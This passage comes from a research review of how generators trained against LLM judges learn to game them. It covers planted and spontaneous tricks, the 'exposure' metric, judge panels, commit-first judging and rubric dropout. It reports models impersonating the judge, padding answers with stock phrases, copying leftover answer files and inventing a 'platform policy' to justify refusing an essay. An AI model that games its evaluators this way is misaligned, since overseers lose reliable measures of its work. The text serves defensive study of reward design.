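In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two, which rewarded blessings in instruction following and the fixed format in health advice, the generator did not exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that it rarely produced those features on those tasks, so training had little to reinforce. A flaw in a judge that is harmless with one generator may therefore do a lot of harm with another.

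The generator exploited some features much sooner than others. Self-praise took 460 and 478 training steps on the two tasks, while blessings took 68 and the chosen words took 91 and 116. Early in training, self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, so the rubric score worked against it. The chosen words and the blessings were about as common in both. With only six runs this pattern is tentative, but if it holds, a loop will first exploit the biases that already accompany good work, which are also the ones a developer is least likely to find suspicious.

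Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. On HealthBench, the generator scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Since the bonus was the only deliberate difference between the last two runs, this is better causal evidence than the correlations from Mahmoud and colleagues. But an LLM again scored quality, and a natural bias may be weaker than a bonus of 0.5.

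### Gaming, software faults and wrong labels in prompt optimisation

In prompt optimisation, any trick for gaming the judge is written into the prompt, where a person can read it. Wahi ran loops in which an optimiser model rewrote the instructions of an agent that reviews contracts. One judge checked whether the agent's rationale for flagging a clause matched a human reviewer's. This judge heavily weighted certain standard terms, so the optimiser added an instruction to open every rationale with a stock passage full of them. The pass rate for rationales rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

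This is clearly gaming, though the judge may have been wrong to reject some of the newly accepted rationales before. In another case, the agent and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement but gave different valid reasons, and the judge failed the agent because a standard phrase was missing. The test suites with rationales were also small, with at most 19 cases. The 23.1 per cent pass rate matches 3 out of 13, but no whole number out of 13 gives 80 per cent, so the two pass rates probably cover different sets of cases.

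Several other failures that Wahi reports would look the same on a chart of scores, although no judge was fooled. In one, the prompt that lost its rubric won because the software filled in 3 out of 5 wherever a rating was missing, and the reference scores happened to be closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the mistake, but also counts it among the rejections made by the system's automatic checks, so it is unclear whether those checks would have stopped it. Software errors could also count against a sound prompt. After one rewrite, an agent returned correct findings as a list, and the scoring script crashed because it required a different format. Depending on the setup, the crash either stopped the run or gave the prompt a score of zero.

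A wrong label did more lasting harm. The program that turned reviewers' feedback into labels recorded a clause as compliant if it didn't find a particular piece of text. A reviewer noted that one agreement lacked tax clauses required by law, but the program still assigned the label "compliant". When the agent correctly flagged the omission, the judge marked this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to remove the false alarm. A better judge would not have helped, because the judge was correctly applying the label.

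In early runs, agents could also open files left over from previous evaluations and copy the expected answers. One agent passed all 47 cases in a suite, but only 68.1 per cent in a clean environment without tools. The perfect score revealed the copying, because one case was faulty and could be passed only by flagging an ordinary full stop as a serious violation.

Of these failures, only the stock passage is judge gaming in the sense used here. The others need different fixes, such as treating a missing rating as an error, checking labels against reviewers' comments, and preventing the agent from seeing the answers. Rewriting the judge's instructions after every suspicious rise in scores will not fix them.

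Wahi's second paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), contrasts a loop that keeps revising one answer with a loop that edits a prompt for later use. A misleading explanation may spoil the one answer being revised, but a misleading instruction saved in a prompt can affect a whole class of answers. A developer can, though, compare versions of the prompt and go back to an older one.

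### Two earlier studies with human readers

Unlike the studies above, which measured the final result with judges or labels, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) collected new human ratings in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 college application essays and had one model play both judge and author. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and gave written feedback, the author revised the essay, and the cycle repeated five times. Three human readers then graded each version using the same rubric, and no reader saw two versions from the same series.

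With GPT-3.5, the human ratings fell in the last round while the judge's scores stayed high. Readers saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. The essays' depth, detail and style stopped improving after one revision or got worse towards the end. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but the human ratings were rising again by the later rounds.

Another copy of the GPT-3.5 judge, which read each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The judge that saw the conversation seems to have scored more generously as it went on. This is closer to drift in the judge than to what Zhou measured, where the original judge also overrated the later answers. In one published example, the first revision mostly reworded sentences, yet the judge's mark for detail rose from 5 to 8. The gap between the judge and the readers was no longer statistically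 significant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Giving the judge only the current draft is therefore an easy precaution, at least with models of that generation.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes an evolutionary search for texts that are good and varied, such as stories about a spy and a politician. The search sorts texts into cells, for example from romance to horror, and replaces the text in a cell whenever a new one scores higher. The quality score depends on how much more likely a language model is to answer "yes" than "no" when asked whether the text is good or on topic. Two people rated each of 140 texts from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced it.

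Overall, texts with higher scores from the model also had higher human ratings, but the two were not correlated among the texts with the highest scores, from 0.995 to 1. According to the paper, people "maybe" preferred texts with slightly lower scores, which is too tentative to conclude that human ratings fell in that range. But even a flat relationship is a problem for a selection loop, because the loop keeps choosing among those top-scoring texts.

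The human ratings also shrank the method's advantage. The search clearly beat every alternative when the model scored the texts, but when people scored them, its combined score for quality and variety was 0.772, against 0.767 for sampling repeatedly from a fixed prompt without search. The fixed prompt had higher average quality, 4.1 against 3.9. These averages rest on 15 texts per method, and the raters were the paper's authors and their colleagues, so the small differences mean little.

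Later work has done more to improve the search than to settle this question. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) reports a combined score of 63.3 for creative writing, compared with 44.8 for the 2023 method. This score adds up the quality of the best text in each cell, so it is only as reliable as the quality measure is for those texts. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports 89.9 per cent agreement between a judge and people, compared with 91.6 per cent among people. That is encouraging for stories in general, but the agreement may not hold for the few that a selection loop would keep.

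Zhao and colleagues' MADE system splits a request into separate requirements, partly to make judging more stable, since judges tend to favour longer outputs. In the medical runs, the judge gave a separate verdict on each criterion and the answers still nearly tripled in length, which suggests that splitting the judgement does not remove this bias.

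## Testing a judge for exploitable flaws before the run

Most of the flaws described so far were in the judge or its rubric before training began, so a developer can look for them before the run. Some of these checks don't need an answer key. For example, an empty answer is always wrong, so a judge that accepts one is flawed.

### Why average accuracy misses these flaws

A judge's accuracy is an average over the answers in the validation sample. If one answer in a thousand is a lone punctuation mark and the judge accepts every such answer, its accuracy drops by only a tenth of a percentage point. But if a generator learns to produce only these answers, the judge will be wrong every time.

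Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such a flaw when a training run collapsed. The generator had begun to write only a few stock words announcing a solution, without giving one, and the judge rewarded it. They then gave a range of judges ten near-empty answers to questions from five benchmarks. The judges could see the correct answer, which should have made the near-empty ones easy to reject. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8 per cent of the time, although its kappa with people on ordinary answers was 0.88. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had a lower kappa, 0.80, but accepted only 12.6 per cent.

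A more accurate judge can be a worse choice for training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to compare mathematical answers with a reference. Among cases that a rule-based checker had rejected, this raised the share of correct answers the model recognised from 49 to 62 per cent. But after about 450 training steps, a generator learned to fool the fine-tuned judge with single symbols and gibberish, which did not happen with the original model.

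But the original judge had many flaws. Huang, Zeng and colleagues fed both judges known tricks directly, a method called static probing. The original accepted gibberish 20.8 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned version 10.6 per cent. For bare symbols, the rates were 23.6 per cent for the original and 29.5 per cent for the fine-tuned version. Nobody could have predicted from these rates alone which judge the generator would exploit.

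Accuracy is a poor guide in creative writing too. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a judge that reasons before it picks the better of two stories. Training raised its agreement with a larger reference judge from 60.0 to 83.2 per cent. A generator trained against the improved judge reached an Elo rating of 803, based on the reference judge's verdicts, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a generator trained against the unimproved judge. Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate, but produced better-rated generators in seven of eight matched settings. The reference judge also gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may favour the same kinds of story, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

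### Multiplying acceptance by propensity

Training can reinforce a trick only if the generator produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate.

Propensity is the share of the starting generator's responses that follow a given pattern. The false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern. Exposure is therefore the number of rewarded responses of that kind to expect in each training step, before training changes anything. A developer can measure it as follows:

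1. Collect known kinds of empty or wrong answer. Examples are bare punctuation, random characters, an introduction with no solution, an unsupported claim to be correct, and text that poses as an instruction to the judge.
2. Give each one to the judge on several hundred problems and record how often the judge accepts it.
3. Sample several thousand responses from the starting generator and count how often each pattern appears.
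4. Multiply the two rates by the number of responses per step, and rank the patterns.

The second step has to use the same prompt, settings and kind of problem as the real run. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted one stock opening phrase on 4 to 24 per cent of problems, depending on the benchmark. Lyu and colleagues tested the same model and phrase with a different prompt and different problems, and the model accepted the phrase on 86 per cent of them.

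Suppose the generator produces 256 responses per step. Three per cent of them open with a false claim of authority, and the judge accepts 61 per cent of those. Another 1 per cent state that the answer is correct but only hint at a proof, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of those.

| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 3% | 0.61 | 256 × 0.03 × 0.61 = 4.7 |
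| Gesture at a proof | 1% | 0.90 | 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.3 |

The second pattern fools the judge more easily, but the first earns twice as many rewards per step, so the generator should exploit that one first. In the main experiments, exploitation began at a step number of roughly 280 divided by the exposure, which would be about step 60 for the first pattern and about step 120 for the second if it had no competition from the first.

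### How well exposure predicted exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using one of seven judges as the only reward. They audited 14 patterns, which the model produced by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03.

The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. They trained three versions of the model, and each pattern made up 0.3 per cent of the examples for one version, 1.2 per cent for another and 4 per cent for the third. The same judge therefore graded models with different propensities to produce the same pattern. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of answers that showed it, were wrong and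 were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first exploited pattern had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 of the 12, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

Six further runs provide a cleaner test because Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns in each and recorded their predictions before training. In four runs, the more common pattern won even though the judge accepted the other more readily. In the other two, the slightly rarer pattern won because the judge accepted it three times as often. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in all six runs, but exploitation began somewhat earlier than the timing formula predicted.

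Exposure also helps explain the puzzle from Huang, Zeng and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues trained against the same two judges on hard problems, and the generator exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original in only one of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the planted patterns on 63 and 61 per cent of problems, compared with 13 and 37 per cent for the original. With the original judge, the patterns' exposure was therefore usually too low for the generator to exploit them.

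Exposure is only slightly better than the false-positive rate at predicting whether a generator will exploit a given pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one 97 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the false-positive rate. So probing the judge is still worthwhile for a developer who can't sample the generator.

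Fixing only the top-ranked pattern isn't enough. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern that had dominated an earlier run, the generator exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Also, in three of the six two-pattern runs, the pattern that was initially less common had replaced the other by step 300, because the judge accepted it more often and the generator still produced it occasionally.

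### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

The main runs used a set of hard problems, which the model could solve in one or two of eight attempts, and a set of easy ones, which it could solve in five to seven. The model exploited planted patterns in 12 of 21 runs on the hard problems and in none of 12 on the easy ones.

The likely reason is that GRPO rewards an answer relative to the others in its group, here eight answers to the same problem. With a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and a share *q* accepted, each accepted answer receives

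advantage = √(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*).

On a hard problem, a trick may be the only one of the eight answers that the judge accepts, in which case *q* is 1/8 and the advantage is 2.5. On an easy problem where the judge accepts six of the eight, the advantage is 0.5. In the first ten steps of the actual runs, an accepted trick carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones.

A trick must also be accepted more often than the generator's usual answers. The vulnerable judges accepted 61 to 67 per cent of all responses to easy problems, so a pattern with a 61 per cent acceptance rate gained nothing. On hard problems, where they accepted about 20 per cent of responses, the same pattern was a large improvement. This explains the one failed prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern, where the judge accepted the predicted winner 30 per cent of the time, barely more than the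 26 per cent for all responses. A developer can allow for this by comparing each pattern's false-positive rate with the judge's overall pass rate, which again needs no answer key.

The hard and easy problems came from partly different collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause. If difficulty is the main cause, self-improving systems are especially at risk, since developers usually train them on problems the systems can't yet solve reliably.

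### From planted tricks to ordinary mistakes

The evidence for exposure comes from one small generator, runs of 300 steps, and judges that saw a reference answer. The patterns were planted, and three control runs without planting showed no exploitation. The results are good evidence about which known trick a generator will exploit first once it produces several, but much weaker evidence about how often exploitation occurs without planting.

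Larger generators can find such tricks unaided. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics against a weaker judge that had no reference answers. With nothing planted, the generator learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge. About 90 per cent of its answers did this by 30 per cent of the way through training.

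A list of tricks also leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as the neatly presented arithmetic errors that Zhou's judge accepted. To test for these, a developer needs some problems with known answers, then samples the generator's responses to them and counts the wrong responses that the judge accepts. This count combines propensity and acceptance, and it is the first term of the judge–truth gap.

The wrong answers used to test a judge should come from the generator itself. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a judge can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models as both generators and judges, and found that judges missed more of the errors made by stronger generators. Testing a judge on mistakes from an old, weak model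 would therefore make it look safer than it is.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran this kind of audit on programming tasks, with unit tests in place of a judge. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flagged those that passed the usual three or so tests but failed a set of about a hundred others. Tasks with many flagged programs tended to be the ones where training later rewarded wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). But these false rewards did little measurable harm in 400 training steps, as the generator trained on the usual tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind one trained on the larger set.

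### Judges that see no reference answer

False rewards did more harm in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), which used reference-free judges. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K. The experiments covered 12 pairings of a generator with a frozen judge of up to 8 billion parameters. Each judge read the problem and the solution and answered yes or no, without reasoning first.

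Wang measured a judge's ability before training by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Unlike the false-positive rate, the AUC doesn't depend on where the developer sets the threshold for acceptance.

Wang measured the depth of gaming as the rise in the false-positive rate divided by the largest possible rise. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the judge ends up accepting every wrong answer. The table gives the results for the smaller generator, with acceptance and accuracy measured on 200 held-out problems at the start and at step 150.

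| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Depth of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
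| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, while held-out accuracy stayed flat or fell. The largest average gain in accuracy at any point in any pairing was 3.7 percentage points, about the size of the sampling error. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

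As a control, Wang rewarded correct answers directly. The larger generator then gained 5.4 points, so the judges had caused its lack of progress. The smaller one gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might not have learned much even from a perfect judge. But the steep falls in the table, such as from 33 to 2 per cent, did not occur in the control.

Judges that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones were usually gamed less deeply. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the depth of gaming was −0.69 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone was a poor guide, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

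Wang also looked for a better predictor than AUC, using a written rule to pick one of eight candidates. The chosen predictor was based on how steeply the chance of a correct answer rose with the judge's raw score. In absolute value, its correlation with the depth of gaming on the first eight pairings was 0.95, against 0.76 for AUC. Wang then tested it, unchanged, on three new judges. AUC ranked all three correctly, while the new predictor got one pair the wrong way round. Random guessing would rank three judges correctly one time in six, so the test can't show which predictor is better. It does suggest caution about any predictor chosen for its fit to a handful of runs.

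### The judge's ability or the gap to the generator

Kenton and colleagues argue that gaming gets worse when the judge is weaker than the generator. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The generator's accuracy peaked at about 73 per cent and then declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with correctness. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, the generator gamed it sooner.

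Weakening a judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap, so this result fits either explanation. Wang tried to separate them with two comparisons chosen in advance. In the first, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small generator than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger generator. If the lead were decisive, the smaller judge should have resisted gaming for at least as long as the larger one. Instead, the depth of gaming reached 0.5 after about 26 steps with the smaller judge and 90 with the larger. The other comparison showed the same pattern, with 19 steps against 37.

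These comparisons favour the judge's own ability, but not conclusively. Over all 12 pairings, the correlation between the depth of gaming and the gap was −0.30, and the data are too few to distinguish this reliably from the −0.69 for AUC. Wang also hardly tested the situation that concerns Kenton and colleagues, since only one judge was smaller than its generator, and it solved about as many problems as its generator.

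Other studies support parts of both explanations. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that judges that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers, but that the same judge missed more errors when the generator was stronger. In the story-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges kept improving the generator's ratings even when the judge was already larger than the generator, so matching the generator's size is not enough. A more decisive experiment would keep one judge fixed and train a range of generators against it, from much weaker than the judge to much stronger.

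If the gap between the generator's ability and the judge's matters most, a judge that passes an audit at the start will become easier to fool as the generator improves. If the judge's own ability matters more, the audit should stay valid for longer. Even then, the propensities in the exposure formula start to change with the first training step, so a developer has reason to repeat the audit during the run.

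## Making the judge harder to exploit

If an audit finds that a judge accepts many wrong answers, the developer can add more judges, make the judge solve the task before it grades, use a stronger judge, or change what the judge rewards. Zhou tried several of these defences on the same generator, the Qwen3-4B model that had trained on its own verdicts. The table shows the share of the generator's wrong answers that were still accepted under each defence.

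| How the verdict is reached | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B scores the answer | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B scores it | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B scores it | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B scores it | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept it | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B is told to solve the problem, then scores it | – | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B writes its own answer first, then compares | – | 1% |
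| Qwen3-4B solves the problem without seeing the answer | 1% | 1% |

The two rows with a dash come from a subset of 128 questions and the others from the full test set.

### More judges

Llama, Gemma and the larger Qwen model took no part in the training, yet all three accepted more wrong answers afterwards, so the generator had learned more than the quirks of its own judge. The panel of three model families, which accepted an answer only if all its members did, accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers, barely fewer than Llama alone. The average over three random seeds was 65 per cent. The panel in the table also rejected more than a third of the correct answers.

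Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge responds to the same signal, an answer's plausibility *s*. Let *q*ᵢ(*s*) be the chance that judge *i* accepts a wrong answer with that plausibility. If each *q*ᵢ rises with *s* and the verdicts are otherwise independent, then

panel's false-positive rate = average of *q*₁(*s*) × *q*₂(*s*) × *q*₃(*s*) ≥ FPR₁ × FPR₂ × FPR₃.

Requiring several judges to agree gives less protection when they tend to accept the same wrong answers. Suppose that half the wrong answers are crude and half are polished, and that each of three judges accepts 20 per cent of the crude ones and 80 per cent of the polished ones. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5 per cent of the time, but because their errors overlap, they do so 26 per cent of the time. If training makes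 every wrong answer polished, all three accept 51 per cent of them. A majority vote would then accept 90 per cent, more than any single judge, because voting amplifies a bias that the judges share.

The model doesn't prove that panels always fail, because plausible wrong answers are sure to get through only if every judge is nearly certain to accept them. Llama still rejected 43 per cent of them after training. The argument also doesn't cover a panel member that runs the code or looks up the fact, since that member's verdict depends on more than plausibility.

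Training against the panel itself gave worse results. The generator learned to produce answers that all three judges accepted, and the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41 to 73 per cent with no change in accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 56 per cent of the wrong answers before this training and 85 per cent after it. That rise is larger than the one in the table, though the two results come from different sets of questions. Training against Llama alone, a judge from another model family, helped somewhat but still left a judge–truth gap of 40 points, compared with 61 when the generator judged itself.

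Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the same limit for panels that average their scores. If each judge's error is a shared part plus an independent individual part, then with *J* judges

variance of the average error = variance of shared part + (variance of individual part / *J*).

Adding judges shrinks only the second term, the judges' individual errors. Disagreement between judges also reflects only these errors, so a developer can't find shared errors by looking for answers on which the judges disagree. If all the judges overrate an answer by the same amount, their scores look exactly as they would for a better answer.

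Averaging still helped a little in their experiment. A small generator wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and a panel of five judges picked the best answer to each problem. The panel's picks were correct 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge's (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8), and its scores were less inflated. But the panel picked a correct answer for only 10 per cent of the problems, while a perfect judge would have done so for 37 per cent. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average.

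Large models share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine frontier models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The nine carried about as much information as two independent votes, and the best single judge did at least as well as the panel. The standard formula for the number of effective votes is

effective votes = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1) × average correlation between errors).

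Nine judges that are worth two independent votes have an average correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, adding more judges would never make the panel worth more than 2.3 independent votes.

Judges can also wrongly reject the same correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two generators to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges were strict and tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist. The 750 training questions included 12 such capitals that the generator could already name, and a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of them. After training, on questions outside the training set, the two generators answered "I don't know" for 85 and 95 per cent of the former capitals they could name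 before. Overall accuracy and the rate of "I don't know" would not have revealed the loss.

### An independent answer first

Two of the instructions in Zhou's table look similar but had very different results. One told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the candidate if uncertain, and it still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers. The other, called commit-first judging, accepted 1.2 per cent. It works as follows:

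1. The judge receives the problem and the candidate.
2. Before comparing anything, it writes down its own final answer.
3. It accepts the candidate only if the two answers match.

On the coat problem, a judge that has written "75" must reject candidate A's 80, however clear the explanation, and accept candidate C's 75 despite the careless typing. Under the other instruction, the judge still gives a score at the end, which the candidate's explanation can influence.

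Zhou credits the improvement to the early commitment. But commit-first judging also replaces the score with a check of whether the answers match, and the judge may have had more tokens to work with. In a later experiment with Gemma as the generator, the model that solved the problems could write up to 2,048 tokens with reasoning turned on, while the scoring judge could write only 256. The whole procedure clearly works on these problems, but it is less certain how much each change contributes.

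The judge's own error rate limits its false positives. It can accept a wrong candidate only by writing the same wrong answer, and whenever it does that, its own answer is wrong. Therefore

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy,

where the accuracy is measured on the problems that the candidate got wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93 per cent of the problems, which gives a limit of 7 per cent. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers often differ. The limit also provides a test of independence. A judge that can solve 93 per cent of the problems by itself but accepts 72 per cent of wrong answers must be letting the candidate influence it.

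Zhou also used the independent solution as the training reward and hid the candidate from the judge. Over two rounds and three seeds, this method accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With Gemma as the generator and Qwen3-4B as the solver, the false-positive rate stayed near 0.5 per cent in all three seeds. The defence prevented gaming but did not improve the generators' accuracy, though even a real answer key had added little in the Qwen loop.

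The method fails when the judge can't solve the task. On the best-of-16 programming test, Zhou had each judge write its own solution before scoring. The gap between approval and correctness fell from 38 to 23 points with the 8-billion-parameter judge, but rose from 59 to 64 points with the 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion one. Because two correct programs can look quite different, these judges could not rely on an exact match with their own solutions, so the limit derived above does not strictly apply.

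This is a serious restriction for self-improvement. If a judge solves 93 per cent of the problems, a developer could train on its answers directly. On problems at the edge of what any available model can do, the judge might be right 30 per cent of the time. The limit would then be 70 per cent, which offers little protection, and the judge would also reject many correct answers.

The other weakness is errors that the judge shares with the generator. If both believe that equal percentages cancel, the judge writes "80" and accepts candidate A. Suppose the judge and the generator each get 30 per cent of problems wrong, independently of each other, but give the same wrong answer whenever both fail. The judge's false-positive rate would then be 30 per cent. Selection would favour the shared mistakes, because they are the only wrong answers that earn a reward. Zhou saw no rise in shared mistakes,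 but two rounds with an accurate solver are a weak test.

Yue and Vance applied the same idea without a judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the generator. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. Across six pairings of a model with a dataset, generators trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained with the real answer key, and they kept about nine in ten of the former capitals they knew. In one pairing the score was 3.4 points lower than with the real key. That generator was so overconfident that its answers were right only half the time even when 29 of 32 agreed, so choosing the cut-off takes some labelled questions. The method can teach a model when to answer, but it can't teach it facts it doesn't know.

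### Could a judge commit first on open-ended work?

For tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing an essay or giving advice, Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead of an answer, but leaves this to future work. The judge could also write its own response and use it as a reference. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried this with 11 models on 21 tasks in *Do Before You Judge*. Models' ability to judge a task then correlated much more strongly with their ability to do it, but the experiment did not include a generator trained to score well with the judge.

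One example from Liu and colleagues suggests that telling the judge to answer first is not enough. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares two responses, and on the harder prompts it must write its own answer before comparing them. A generator trained against another judge was asked for a short program, and it added invented formatting rules to its response as if the user had asked for them. GPT-4.1 followed those rules in its own answer, copied the program, and ruled that the other response had failed to meet the requirements.

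A safer design would use two separate model calls. The first, which never sees the candidate, would write a response, a list of requirements or some tests, and the second would compare the candidate with what the first wrote. This would stop the candidate from shaping the reference, but the comparison would still take judgement, since two good essays can have little in common, and the error limit for matching answers would not carry over. Rubrics written before training already resemble this design, and generators exploit their omissions. The design appears to be untested as a defence for selection loops on open-ended work.

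### Stronger judges and judges that reason

Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to game. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold standard and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges reasoned first, and others scored immediately. They then trained three generators against these judges on general instructions for up to 1,200 steps.

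Every judge that didn't reason was eventually gamed. The scores it gave climbed, mostly to the maximum of 9, while the gold-standard scores fell. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later. Neither a penalty for moving away from the original model nor rubrics written by the gold-standard judge prevented the gaming, although the rubrics slightly improved agreement with the gold-standard judge.

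With 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. Agreement measured beforehand would not have predicted this, because the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard slightly less than a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 against 0.88).

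But when Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring outputs, they found that the generator had learned to mislead the gold-standard judge as well. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, a trained Llama model refused, citing a "platform policy" against writing essays. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and the text of the made-up policy. The gold-standard judge treated the policy as real and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. All 100 outputs the researchers inspected used this strategy. The judge's instructions already warned against such tricks, and several attempts to strengthen the instructions failed.

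The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which is an OpenAI model like the gold-standard judge. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 chose this 8-billion-parameter Llama model's responses over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 per cent of the time, which placed the Llama model above Gemini 2.5. A person reading a few of the responses would have seen the problem.

The judges' training suggests why the gold standard was fooled. The successful reasoning judges had first learned to imitate its reasoning. When the researchers trained judges only to match its scores, the gold-standard scores no longer kept rising and the usual gaming returned. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the reasoning to be effective. A less favourable explanation is that the small judges learned the gold standard's weaknesses by imitating it, so whatever fooled them also fooled it. The trick also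 fooled GPT-4.1, which the small judges never imitated, but GPT-4.1 and the gold standard come from the same company and may share weaknesses.

These results are worse than those of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose strong rubric judge stayed close to its reference panel. But their runs stopped at step 450, before the trick became dominant here. Steps are not directly comparable between the two studies, but a run that shows no gaming for a few hundred steps is weak evidence about a longer one. Reasoning seems worthwhile where it lets the judge check something, as in mathematics, but on open-ended work it may only make the judge take longer to fool.

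### Changing the rubric at every step

A fixed rubric gives the generator a fixed target. If opening with a tidy list always satisfies "well organised", training rewards the list at every step, whatever the answer says. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, propose leaving out a random part of the rubric each time. With *m* = 1 for a criterion that stays and *m* = 0 for one that is left out,

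reward = (*m*₁*w*₁*v*₁ + … + *m*ₖ*w*ₖ*v*ₖ) / (*m*₁*w*₁ + … + *m*ₖ*w*ₖ),

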